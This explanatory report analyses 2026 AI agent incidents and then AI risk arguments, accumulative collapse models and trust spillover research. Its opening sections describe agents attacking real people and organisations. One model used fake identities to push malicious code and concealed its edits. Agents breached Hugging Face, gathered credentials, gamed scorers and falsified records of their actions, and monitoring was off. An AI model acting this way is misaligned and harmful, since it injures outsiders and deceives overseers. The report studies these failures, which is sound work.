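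In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

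The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

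At first, AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran models through it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, adds that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

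This evidence is awkward because the people in the replays really were simulated, so a model that guessed this was right, even if its reasons were bad. But the replays weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer only because nobody had told it he was real. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

### A warning shot, or a badly contained test

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" that shows capable agents can now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that even this response is too relaxed, because OpenAI still treats the problem as a mostly ordinary one.

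The best evidence for the alarmed reading is what the agents wrote while they worked. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

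The other reading is that the agents did what people had set them up to do. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher never meant. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had given the agents an internet connection and switched off the filters. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, and it had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

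Four incidents at Anthropic fit this reading even better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, where they gained access to other organizations' systems. A model that believed what it was told had some reason to think it was attacking a fake target.

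Poor containment explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they attacked them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were pursuing a score, and they broke their written instructions to get it. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Excessive literalness doesn't explain the attack, because an agent that took those words literally would have reported that it was stuck.

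The literal reading fits AISI's test better, at least for the runs where the task looked impossible. But AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Even where the genie comparison fits, it is not very reassuring, because Wiener's war machine and Bostrom's paper-clip maker also pursue a narrow goal past every limit their makers took for granted. If an agent was only trying to finish its task, it showed on a small scale the mechanism that worries both writers.

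In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. AISI likewise found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Both findings suggest that ordinary users were in little danger from these models. But they don't offer much reassurance about the AI companies' own research networks, where OpenAI had chosen to run the agents without those protections.

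### Which premises the incidents support

The incidents support the claim that AI systems will do seriously harmful things that nobody intended. Before 2026, the evidence came mostly from staged experiments in which researchers made up the company, the victim and the temptation. The 2026 incidents had real victims and surprised the developers.

The incidents also support the idea of instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents went from working out what would help with their own task to collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the whole group. Access to other people's computers looked helpful for passing a test, so the agents sought it without needing to be given a desire for power.

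OpenAI's account of the causes is relevant to how hard it is to train such behavior out. The company searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on because it earned rewards. Agents had also learned in training to pass messages through improvised channels. OpenAI had wanted a model that was persistent and worked well with others, and both traits made the breach worse.

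The record on detecting these incidents is poor, though better monitoring might help. AISI took three days to notice. Anthropic didn't find one of its four incidents, from January, until August. OpenAI had tools that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that claim in hindsight, after studying this incident and improving the monitor.

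The later premises remain largely untested. The accounts describe no goal that outlasted the test. The closest example is how agents handed work on to each other. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others, but they were all trying to beat the same scorer.

These incidents also did not really test whether agents would resist shutdown. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents noted this and waited. Agents got back onto the internet after OpenAI's repairs in early July, so repairs can fail, but the agents were looking for a way to pass their test, and there is little sign that they were trying to defeat the people who had made the repairs. METR also found that agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned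 about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people. An automated scorer is still a form of oversight, so this is only partly reassuring.

The incidents provide the least evidence for the premise about irreversible power. Operators or victims could cancel passwords, rebuild servers and switch off the model to take back everything the agents gained. The damage was also a tiny fraction of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which concerns deployed systems, not ones under test. Because of the incidents, a reader might raise the probability of his third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, from 40% to 60%. With his other figures unchanged, the total would rise from about 5% to just under 8%. That is a real increase, but it would not change the dispute about permanent disempowerment.

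### Why the number of incidents shows little

Comparing incident counts for 2026 with those for earlier years cannot show that AI is slipping out of control, partly because the counts use different units. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one line of activity by a single agent, so they are not equivalent to OpenAI's 19 cases. The Hugging Face breach involved about 700 agents but is usually counted as one incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, groups similar events under the first reported case as "variants", so a recurring problem may not add to its list.

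The number of incidents depends as much on the threshold for counting one as on the unit of counting. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so incidents are common if cheating on a test counts, but very few have done lasting harm to an outsider.

Counts also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so it widened the search to roughly 481 million and found no others as severe. OpenAI's cases may cluster in May and June partly because, after July, its investigators had the most reason to examine those months.

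Companies mostly choose what to disclose, so an honest company can look worse than a secretive one. They can also choose what outsiders examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from July 7 or later. METR's remit did not include whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also admitted that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

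Finally, agents are doing far more work than they did a year ago. If, hypothetically, the number of agent runs grew tenfold while incidents grew fivefold, each run would be half as likely to go wrong. Establishing a trend therefore requires the share of runs that go wrong, such as AISI's nine in 43, measured with the same test on successive models. Total harm depends on the number of incidents, so it could rise even if the rate fell.

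### What would change the estimate

The estimated risk should rise most if operators discover what an agent is doing, try to stop it, and find that it has prepared for this. It would be almost as bad if an agent used a new job to continue something it had begun in an old one, when the new job gave it no reason to. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. That case is less worrying because the agents inherited tools rather than an aim.

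If a product in ordinary use, with all its safeguards on, caused a breach as large as the one at Hugging Face, that would remove the best reason for treating these events as accidents of testing. So would clear evidence that an agent had misled its supervisors over a long period. Greater damage alone would be weaker evidence for the survival argument. If an agent entered a hospital's network by mistake and shut the hospital down, it would do far more harm than the Hugging Face agents did, but we would learn less about whether AI systems can keep power once they have it.

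A year without reported incidents would lower the estimate only slightly, because some of these incidents stayed hidden for a long time. Better evidence would be agents reliably stopping and saying they were stuck when a task was impossible and they could easily cheat. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the risk has gone down, but if the models behave well because they suspect they are being watched, the replays are weak evidence of how they would act unobserved, and researchers will need tests that the models cannot recognize.

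## How many smaller failures could add up to collapse

Operators and victims could undo most of the damage that AI agents did in 2026, and a society can absorb many accidents of that size if it repairs each one before the next arrives. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a society falls behind on these repairs, and many small disruptions wear down its resilience, its ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, until one more shock causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from many emissions that each matter little.

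The hypothesis starts from harms that AI ethics researchers already study, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, and does not require a superintelligent or power-seeking system. Kasirzadeh therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat those harms and existential risk as separate subjects. If she is right, work on those harms also helps to reduce existential risk.

### From disturbance to collapse

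Kasirzadeh takes her four stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. Suppose many electricity suppliers use the same AI model to forecast demand, and an update makes its forecasts too low. The bad forecasts are the disturbance. It spreads when the suppliers buy too little power in advance and have to buy the rest at the last minute, which pushes up prices. Automated trading programs then amplify it by reacting to the higher prices and then to one another. In the last stage, the market crosses a threshold beyond which correcting the forecasts no longer solves the problem, perhaps because so many suppliers have gone bankrupt that nobody can run the market.

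A failure can grow in two ways. In an error cascade, one system's wrong output becomes the next system's input, and the mistake grows as each system builds on the last. In a feedback loop, the effects of a failure make the original problem worse.

Some of the conditions for such a collapse already exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to financial markets, where trading algorithms respond to each other's strategies and produce movements that no single firm controls. Each algorithm may be working as its owner intends, so a cascade can begin without an AI failure in the strict sense. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that whole sectors may in the future rely on the same few models, which would give them a single point of failure.

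The threshold is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Scientists have studied tipping points in ecosystems and the climate, but Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to estimate where one would lie for a civilization.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

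In her version of 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies now watch their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

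In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order. Meanwhile, small errors in AI systems grow into failures of hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars, and civilization may collapse permanently.

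Kasirzadeh gives evidence for many of the smaller risks. She cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of spyware against civil society groups in Poland. She also cites an experiment in which a drug-research company showed that AI could help someone design compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. She relies on general research into networks to explain how failures spread.

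She assumes most of the rest of the story without arguing for it. Her figures for jobs and wealth are not forecasts. She also assumes that the obvious remedy, a universal basic income, falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it, and that the attack succeeds on all three continents. Most importantly, she describes recovery as "extremely challenging" without explaining why the survivors could not rebuild over the following century.

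Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This is a good explanation of how a collapse could become global. A global collapse would also be harder to recover from than a local one, because no intact neighbor would be left to help. But this falls well short of showing that the collapse would be permanent, and the world's economies did recover from Covid.

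The cyberattack is also an odd choice of trigger. The accumulative pathway is distinctive because a modest shock becomes fatal when society is already weak. Losing the power grids of three continents at once would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would test the hypothesis better if it began with something countries have survived before, such as a bad recession or a regional blackout.

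### Institutions that no longer need people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe in which society's systems might work better than ever, rather than breaking down as they do in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. People have some direct control, for example when they vote or choose what to buy, and some influence because institutions cannot run without them. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them. If AI takes over the work and most of the decisions, both the control and the influence weaken. These changes can also reinforce one another, since those who control the economy help to shape culture and politics, which then affect the economy.

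Competition would make this hard to stop. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) points out in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that groups which refuse to hand decisions to AI may lose out to groups that hand them over. AI systems may also do best when they pursue things that are easy to measure, such as GDP, which is only a rough guide to whether people live well. In the end, the economy could be growing and the state very efficient without either serving the population.

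Gradual disempowerment explains permanence better than the perfect storm does, because the people who would want to reverse the change would have lost the means to do so. For example, people cannot put pressure on an employer by striking if it no longer employs anyone. The process also needs no final shock. Each AI system may have done what its owner asked, so this danger from AI need not involve any AI failures.

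The argument is weakest in explaining why people would not act in time, while they still have votes and property and could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that wants more work on the problem, mentions two further reasons for doubt in *Gradual disempowerment*. If we avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced systems may help us deal with this one. Systems that are not scheming against us may also be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe.

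*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which relying on a chatbot may distort a person's beliefs or value judgments, but it treats the loss of human influence over whole institutions as more permanent and structural. Someone who lets a chatbot make one decision can usually still make the next one alone, so studies of chatbot users don't settle whether smaller failures could add up to collapse.

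### A toy model of damage and repair

A small calculation shows what the accumulative hypothesis depends on. The model is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Let R be a society's capacity to deal with problems, with a maximum of 100. Each year there are n disruptions, and each removes d points, so the yearly loss is nd. Society also repairs a share r of the gap between R and 100 every year. Capacity stops changing when the loss equals the repair:

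nd = r(100 − R), and therefore R = 100 − nd/r

Suppose that each disruption removes two points of a society's capacity, and that each year the society repairs a quarter of the gap between its capacity and 100. With four disruptions a year, capacity settles at 68. With ten, it falls from 100 to 80 after one year and 65 after two, before settling at 20. If the society learns to repair half of the gap each year, capacity settles at 60 with the same ten disruptions.

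We therefore cannot tell from the number of disruptions alone whether a society is heading for collapse. Ten a year is close to ruin in one case and tolerable in the other. The outcome depends on whether repair keeps pace, and halving the number of disruptions helps exactly as much as doubling the rate of repair. A list of AI harms, however long, is at best evidence about n and d.

This version of the model also has no point of no return. If disruptions fall from ten a year to four, capacity recovers from 20 to 68, and if they stop, it returns to 100. An accumulation of harms is therefore not enough to produce the permanent collapse that Kasirzadeh describes unless the ability to repair the damage also weakens.

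The model does not cover gradual disempowerment, because a society's capacity could still be close to 100 after its people had lost control of that capacity and of their institutions.

### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that both contain only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that the people in them mostly watch while society slides towards disaster. In the toy model, this means that disruptions keep coming and nobody acts to increase r.

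People have not usually behaved that way. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger job protection and social security than the United States and may cope better with job losses, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

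People can also react before the harm occurs. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect extremely advanced AI, whether or not it exists yet. Such a reaction could redirect or stop the technology, so a prediction of disaster might prove false because enough people believed it.

The scenarios mostly support him. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, which appear as a zigzag in her diagram of the accumulative pathway, but she decides in advance that opposition and reform will fail. When citizens in her account resist surveillance, governments respond by watching them more closely, and a basic income tried in her world of 2040 fails.

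Still, opposition would not necessarily repair the damage. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he thinks that the printing press, another of his examples, probably played a part in Europe's long religious wars. A civil war over AI would be an enormous further disruption, whatever the merits of the cause. Jedlička accepts that a state might suppress unrest and lock in its course for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies' escape from earlier technological traps does not guarantee that they will escape this one.

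Jedlička's criticism is therefore a very strong argument against treating these scenarios as forecasts, but a weaker one against the claim that they are possible. He shows that events could unfold in many different ways, but not that those alternatives would be safer on average.

### When the means of repair fail too

The best reply to Jedlička is that AI may also weaken the people and institutions that would have to respond. Bales made this argument a year earlier and described four ways it could happen.

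Rising inequality could create a group of ambitious people who see no way up, and their struggle with those at the top could weaken the state. Constant emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, much as Covid at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might not notice the damage, or might have little reason to fix it. If disinformation works as well as many people fear, a society may be unable to agree on what its problems are.

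In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) suggest that societies can lose the ability to understand a threat, act on it, or act together. They compare this to HIV, which destroys the immune system that should fight it. The patient may then die of an infection that a healthy person would hardly notice.

Slow harms from AI could be especially hard to understand. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons. There may be no single event to investigate, AI may be only one of several possible causes, and researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, for example, their chatbot use may be a cause of the loneliness or a response to it. A society cannot repair damage it has not noticed, although Li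 and colleagues add that a later intervention can still correct an earlier mistake.

Suppose that in the toy model, the share of the gap that society repairs each year depends on its capacity, R, instead of being fixed. The share falls in proportion to capacity, from 50% when R is close to 100 to 25% when R is 50 and zero when R is zero. The yearly repair is then 0.5 × (R/100) × (100 − R). It peaks at 12.5 points when R is 50, because a society with more capacity has less to repair and one with less capacity is less able to repair it. Each disruption still removes two points.

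| Disruptions a year | Steady level if the repair share stays at 50% | Steady level if the share falls with capacity | Point of no return if the share falls with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 76 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | none | collapse from any level |

With six disruptions a year, the society settles at 60 and seems stable. A 10-point shock does no lasting damage, but a 25-point shock takes it below 40, and from there it declines to zero even if the disruptions never become more frequent. With only four disruptions a year, the same 25-point shock would take it from 80 to 55, and it would recover. This is very close to Kasirzadeh's idea that accumulated damage can make an otherwise survivable shock fatal. Ten disruptions a year, which the society could withstand when its repair share was fixed, now destroy it within ten years without any extra shock.

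The society's decline also becomes unstoppable well before it collapses. In the case with six disruptions, it still has almost 40% of its capacity when this happens. *Disempowerment spirals* makes the same point about real threats and recommends focusing less on the final catastrophe than on the earlier period when people could still prevent it.

Even here, the collapse is permanent only if the disruptions continue. If they stopped when capacity was down to 5, repair would slowly restore it. Many disruptions from AI would probably stop, because a ruined society could not keep its data centers running. But an engineered disease or a war would not end for that reason.

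Bales does not claim that AI will weaken repair overall. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which might reduce other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He sets these effects aside because he is examining how things could go badly wrong. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit they have no "tight argument" that most existential risks take this form.

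### A cascade that really happened

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003 is one of the best-documented cascading failures in any infrastructure, and Kasirzadeh cites research on that year's blackouts. The alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working, and for more than an hour the company's operators did not realize they had a serious problem. Meanwhile, several power lines sagged into trees and shut down. Their electricity moved to other lines, which became overloaded and shut down too. Once the failure spread beyond Ohio, it cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada within minutes.

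The blackout is good evidence for the first three stages of the hypothesis. A local disturbance spread through a connected system, grew, and passed the point where the operators could stop it. The blackout also fits the idea of a disempowerment spiral, because the equipment that should have warned the operators failed first.

The blackout is much weaker evidence about AI. The alarm failed because of an ordinary software bug, and the other main causes were trees and poor coordination. An AI system in the control room might fail in the same way, or it might detect the sagging lines before a tired operator did. There was also no attacker adapting to the operators' response, as there might be in a cyberattack.

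The blackout was even further from permanent collapse. Safety equipment disconnected the failing area from its neighbors, which kept their power and helped with the restart. Most people had electricity again within about two days, though some waited longer, and Congress later made reliability standards mandatory. This quick failure and recovery differs from the accumulative hypothesis, in which many systems weaken over years until they cannot recover. A public service can also survive a cyberattack. The WannaCry attack, which Bales mentions, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly budget.

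Better evidence would come from tracking a society's capacity over time. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure it, starting by defining the shocks a society should be able to cope with and identifying the abilities and resources it would need. This work is at an early stage, and nobody knows whether AI is making societies better or worse at repairing damage. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested" and find only limited evidence about how the parts of resilience interact.

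In the second version of the toy model, the society with four disruptions a year regains about 30% of the ground lost to a small shock in the first year. The society with six regains only about 10%, although it looks just as stable from one year to the next. This suggests that if countries took longer and longer to recover from shocks of the same size, that would be a more worrying sign than a rise in the number of AI incidents.

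## How a failure by one AI system affects trust in the others

If an AI failure lowered trust only in the system that failed, society would lose little, because people could switch to another system. The trust version of the larger claim depends on distrust spreading to systems that had no part in the failure, a form of trust spillover. Psychologists have produced this effect in experiments, though it was often modest. The opinion polls of 2026 are much weaker evidence for it than they seem.

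### From Arkansas to Kentucky

In 2016, an algorithm reassessed the needs of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, and cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung based an experiment on a news article about her. Some participants read that an algorithm had cut her hours, while others read the same article with "person" in place of "algorithm". Everyone then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for a different state, Kentucky, was to get benefits wrong, from 1 for unlikely to 7 for likely.

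The article did not mention Kentucky. Even so, participants who had read about the algorithm gave Kentucky's algorithm an average of 5.32, while those who had read about the person gave Kentucky's employee 4.84. The researchers found similar gaps with other news stories, both in a nationally representative American sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and among people with a background in technology (5.30 versus 4.78).

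The usual measure of such a gap is d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. It was about 0.35 in all three studies, so a random member of the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is small but consistent. It appeared throughout a series of 13 studies with 3,724 participants, all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

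People may simply expect algorithms to make more mistakes than humans do. To reduce the influence of this expectation, all 502 participants in the second study were first told that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. The gap was larger than in the first study (5.44 against 4.77, d = 0.55).

Longoni and colleagues think people generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike. People tend to see members of groups they do not belong to as alike, and few feel they belong with algorithms. In the second study, which supports this explanation, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people doing it at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI, at least as measured by a 16-question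 test, did not weaken the effect. In a later study, the effect was stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology.

### What removed the effect

Two changes to the story made the gap between ratings of the algorithm and ratings of a person disappear. In one study, some participants read that the states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. They gave the next algorithm an average rating of 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person, while participants who had not read this gave it 5.28. In another study, participants read that the second state's algorithm would only make a first calculation and that a person would make the final decision. They rated the chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person deciding alone.

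The first remedy may be harder to use outside the study. Participants read that the algorithms were unlikely to resemble one another, which nearly gave them the answer. A real agency would have to convince people who were already suspicious, and its statement would have to be true. Longoni and colleagues thought it was true of American agencies, which built their own systems or bought them from various contractors. But many AI products now share an underlying model, so it is reasonable to doubt the others when one of them fails. On O'Neill's view of trust, spillover is harmful only if the other systems deserved people's reliance.

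The researchers also compared algorithms with brands. After a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits, participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another brand (4.21). They mostly blamed the brand's scandal on human decisions. This suggests that a failure may do less damage to trust in others when people attribute it to one company's bad management than to algorithms in general.

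Spillover could also change behavior. In a representative sample, people who read about a failed algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits in their own state if the state used an algorithm. The effect was small, and the average participant in both groups still leaned towards applying.

Every group in these studies read about a failure, by either an algorithm or a person. The results show that an algorithm's failure leads to more pessimistic expectations than a person's does, but without a group that read about no failure, they do not show how much the failure itself reduced confidence.

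### An assistant that sabotages the office

In the first study in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted everyone's work, and managers scolded many of the staff. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then judged how likely the assistant was to behave badly, how likely it was to behave well, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also judged assistants of the same kind in general in the same three ways.

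The sabotage lowered people's opinion of the whole group on all three measures, about equally for chatbots and humans. That similarity does not fit well with the work on benefit calculations, where people generalized more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's, even within one narrow job. The results may differ because Longoni and colleagues asked about mistakes, while Manoli and colleagues asked about morality.

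In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and the 684 participants judged the much wider groups of all AIs and all humans. Ezal's sabotage still damaged opinions of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it no longer affected opinions of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest perceived sameness as a possible cause. A simpler explanation is that participants had much less experience of AI than of humans, whom they had known all their lives, so one story could hardly change their view of humanity. If this is right, the double standard should shrink as people use AI more.

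Participants in the second study judged the AI Ezal less harshly than the human Ezal. People may therefore be fairly forgiving of the system that failed and still think worse of AI as a whole.

Both teams used vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read online and responded to at once. Participants had nothing at stake in their answers, and an opinion given just after reading an upsetting story may not last a week. The participants were also American, and Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgments rather than willingness to rely on a system. Perhaps most importantly, participants knew nothing about the second system beyond what they read in the story, whereas someone deciding whether to trust a different chatbot can try it. The vignettes probably exaggerate spillover for products people use every day, but they may be more realistic for systems people cannot test themselves,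 such as an algorithm that calculates benefits.

### When people use the system themselves

Spillover also occurs when people work with AI instead of reading about it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Richardson and colleagues that found a "one bad apple" effect. After people had worked with several algorithms, poor performance by one made them less willing to use unrelated ones.

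Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Participants carried their estimates of the system's accuracy from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks and a sensible user would have started each one with a fresh estimate. People whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Participants also revised their estimates at about half the rate recommended by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on evidence.

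As a rough illustration, suppose a run of errors should lower someone's estimate of a system's accuracy by 20 points. At the rates in this experiment, the person would lower it by about 10 and carry only 3 or 4 points of that loss into the next task. Good impressions carry over in the same way, so people can trust a reliable system at a new task before it has earned that trust. The experiment tested a single system doing several jobs, so it may overstate how much trust or distrust passes from one system to another.

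The effect of repeated failures on trust depends on their pattern as well as their number. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) asked 54 people to solve six puzzles with a robot programmed to fail three times. Three failures of the same kind lowered trust less than three different ones. This makes sense, because people can plan around a known fault, but a series of unrelated faults suggests that the whole machine is unreliable. If people react to news of AI failures in the same way, a year of very different failures would lower trust more than a year of the same familiar error.

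Participants also gave better ratings to a robot that acknowledged the failure, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. In the research that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, explanations combined with apologies are among the most effective ways to repair trust. But a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had given no response to its failure. Trust can also grow when a system is imperfect, as it did among logistics workers who learned to anticipate an AI planning system's suggestions.

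These experiments studied how to repair trust only in the machine that failed. None tested whether an apology from one company would restore trust in its competitors, which is what undoing a spillover would require.

### American opinion around the breach and the warnings

Events in the second half of 2026 make it possible to look for spillover outside the laboratory. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, people inside the industry issued a series of warnings. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic because he feared AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and that another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,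 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would benefit.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

A few pollsters asked the same question before and after at least one of these events. Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question about harm in daily life, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the earlier result. A December poll by Reuters and Ipsos, covered in Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026), allows a comparison with August. Other polls offer only a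 single reading. They include CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and a survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event, or view expressed in a US poll | Share who agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | Bloomberg |
| July 21 | Event: OpenAI discloses the breach | | |
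| August | AI has a negative effect on society | 36% | Reuters |
| August | AI is harmful to humanity | 47% | Lenta.ru |
| Early to mid-September | Event: resignation at Anthropic and warnings from the industry | | |
| September 18 | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most | CBS News |
| September 20 | AI has a negative effect on society | 39% | Reuters |
| September 30 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
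| October 8 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| October 21 | AI is bad for society | 57% | Political Wire |
| December 9 | AI is harmful to humanity | 52% | Lenta.ru |

Differences between the questions probably explain most of the jump in the table from September, when 39% saw a negative effect on society, to October, when 57% called AI bad for society. Half of the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll picked a side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording matters a great deal. For example, 37% chose the middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. In all five surveys, though, more people were negative about AI than positive.

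Americans clearly have a low opinion of AI, but only the repeated questions can show whether that opinion fell after the breach. The rise from 36% to 39% was a record for that question, but the September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so a change of 3 points could easily be chance.

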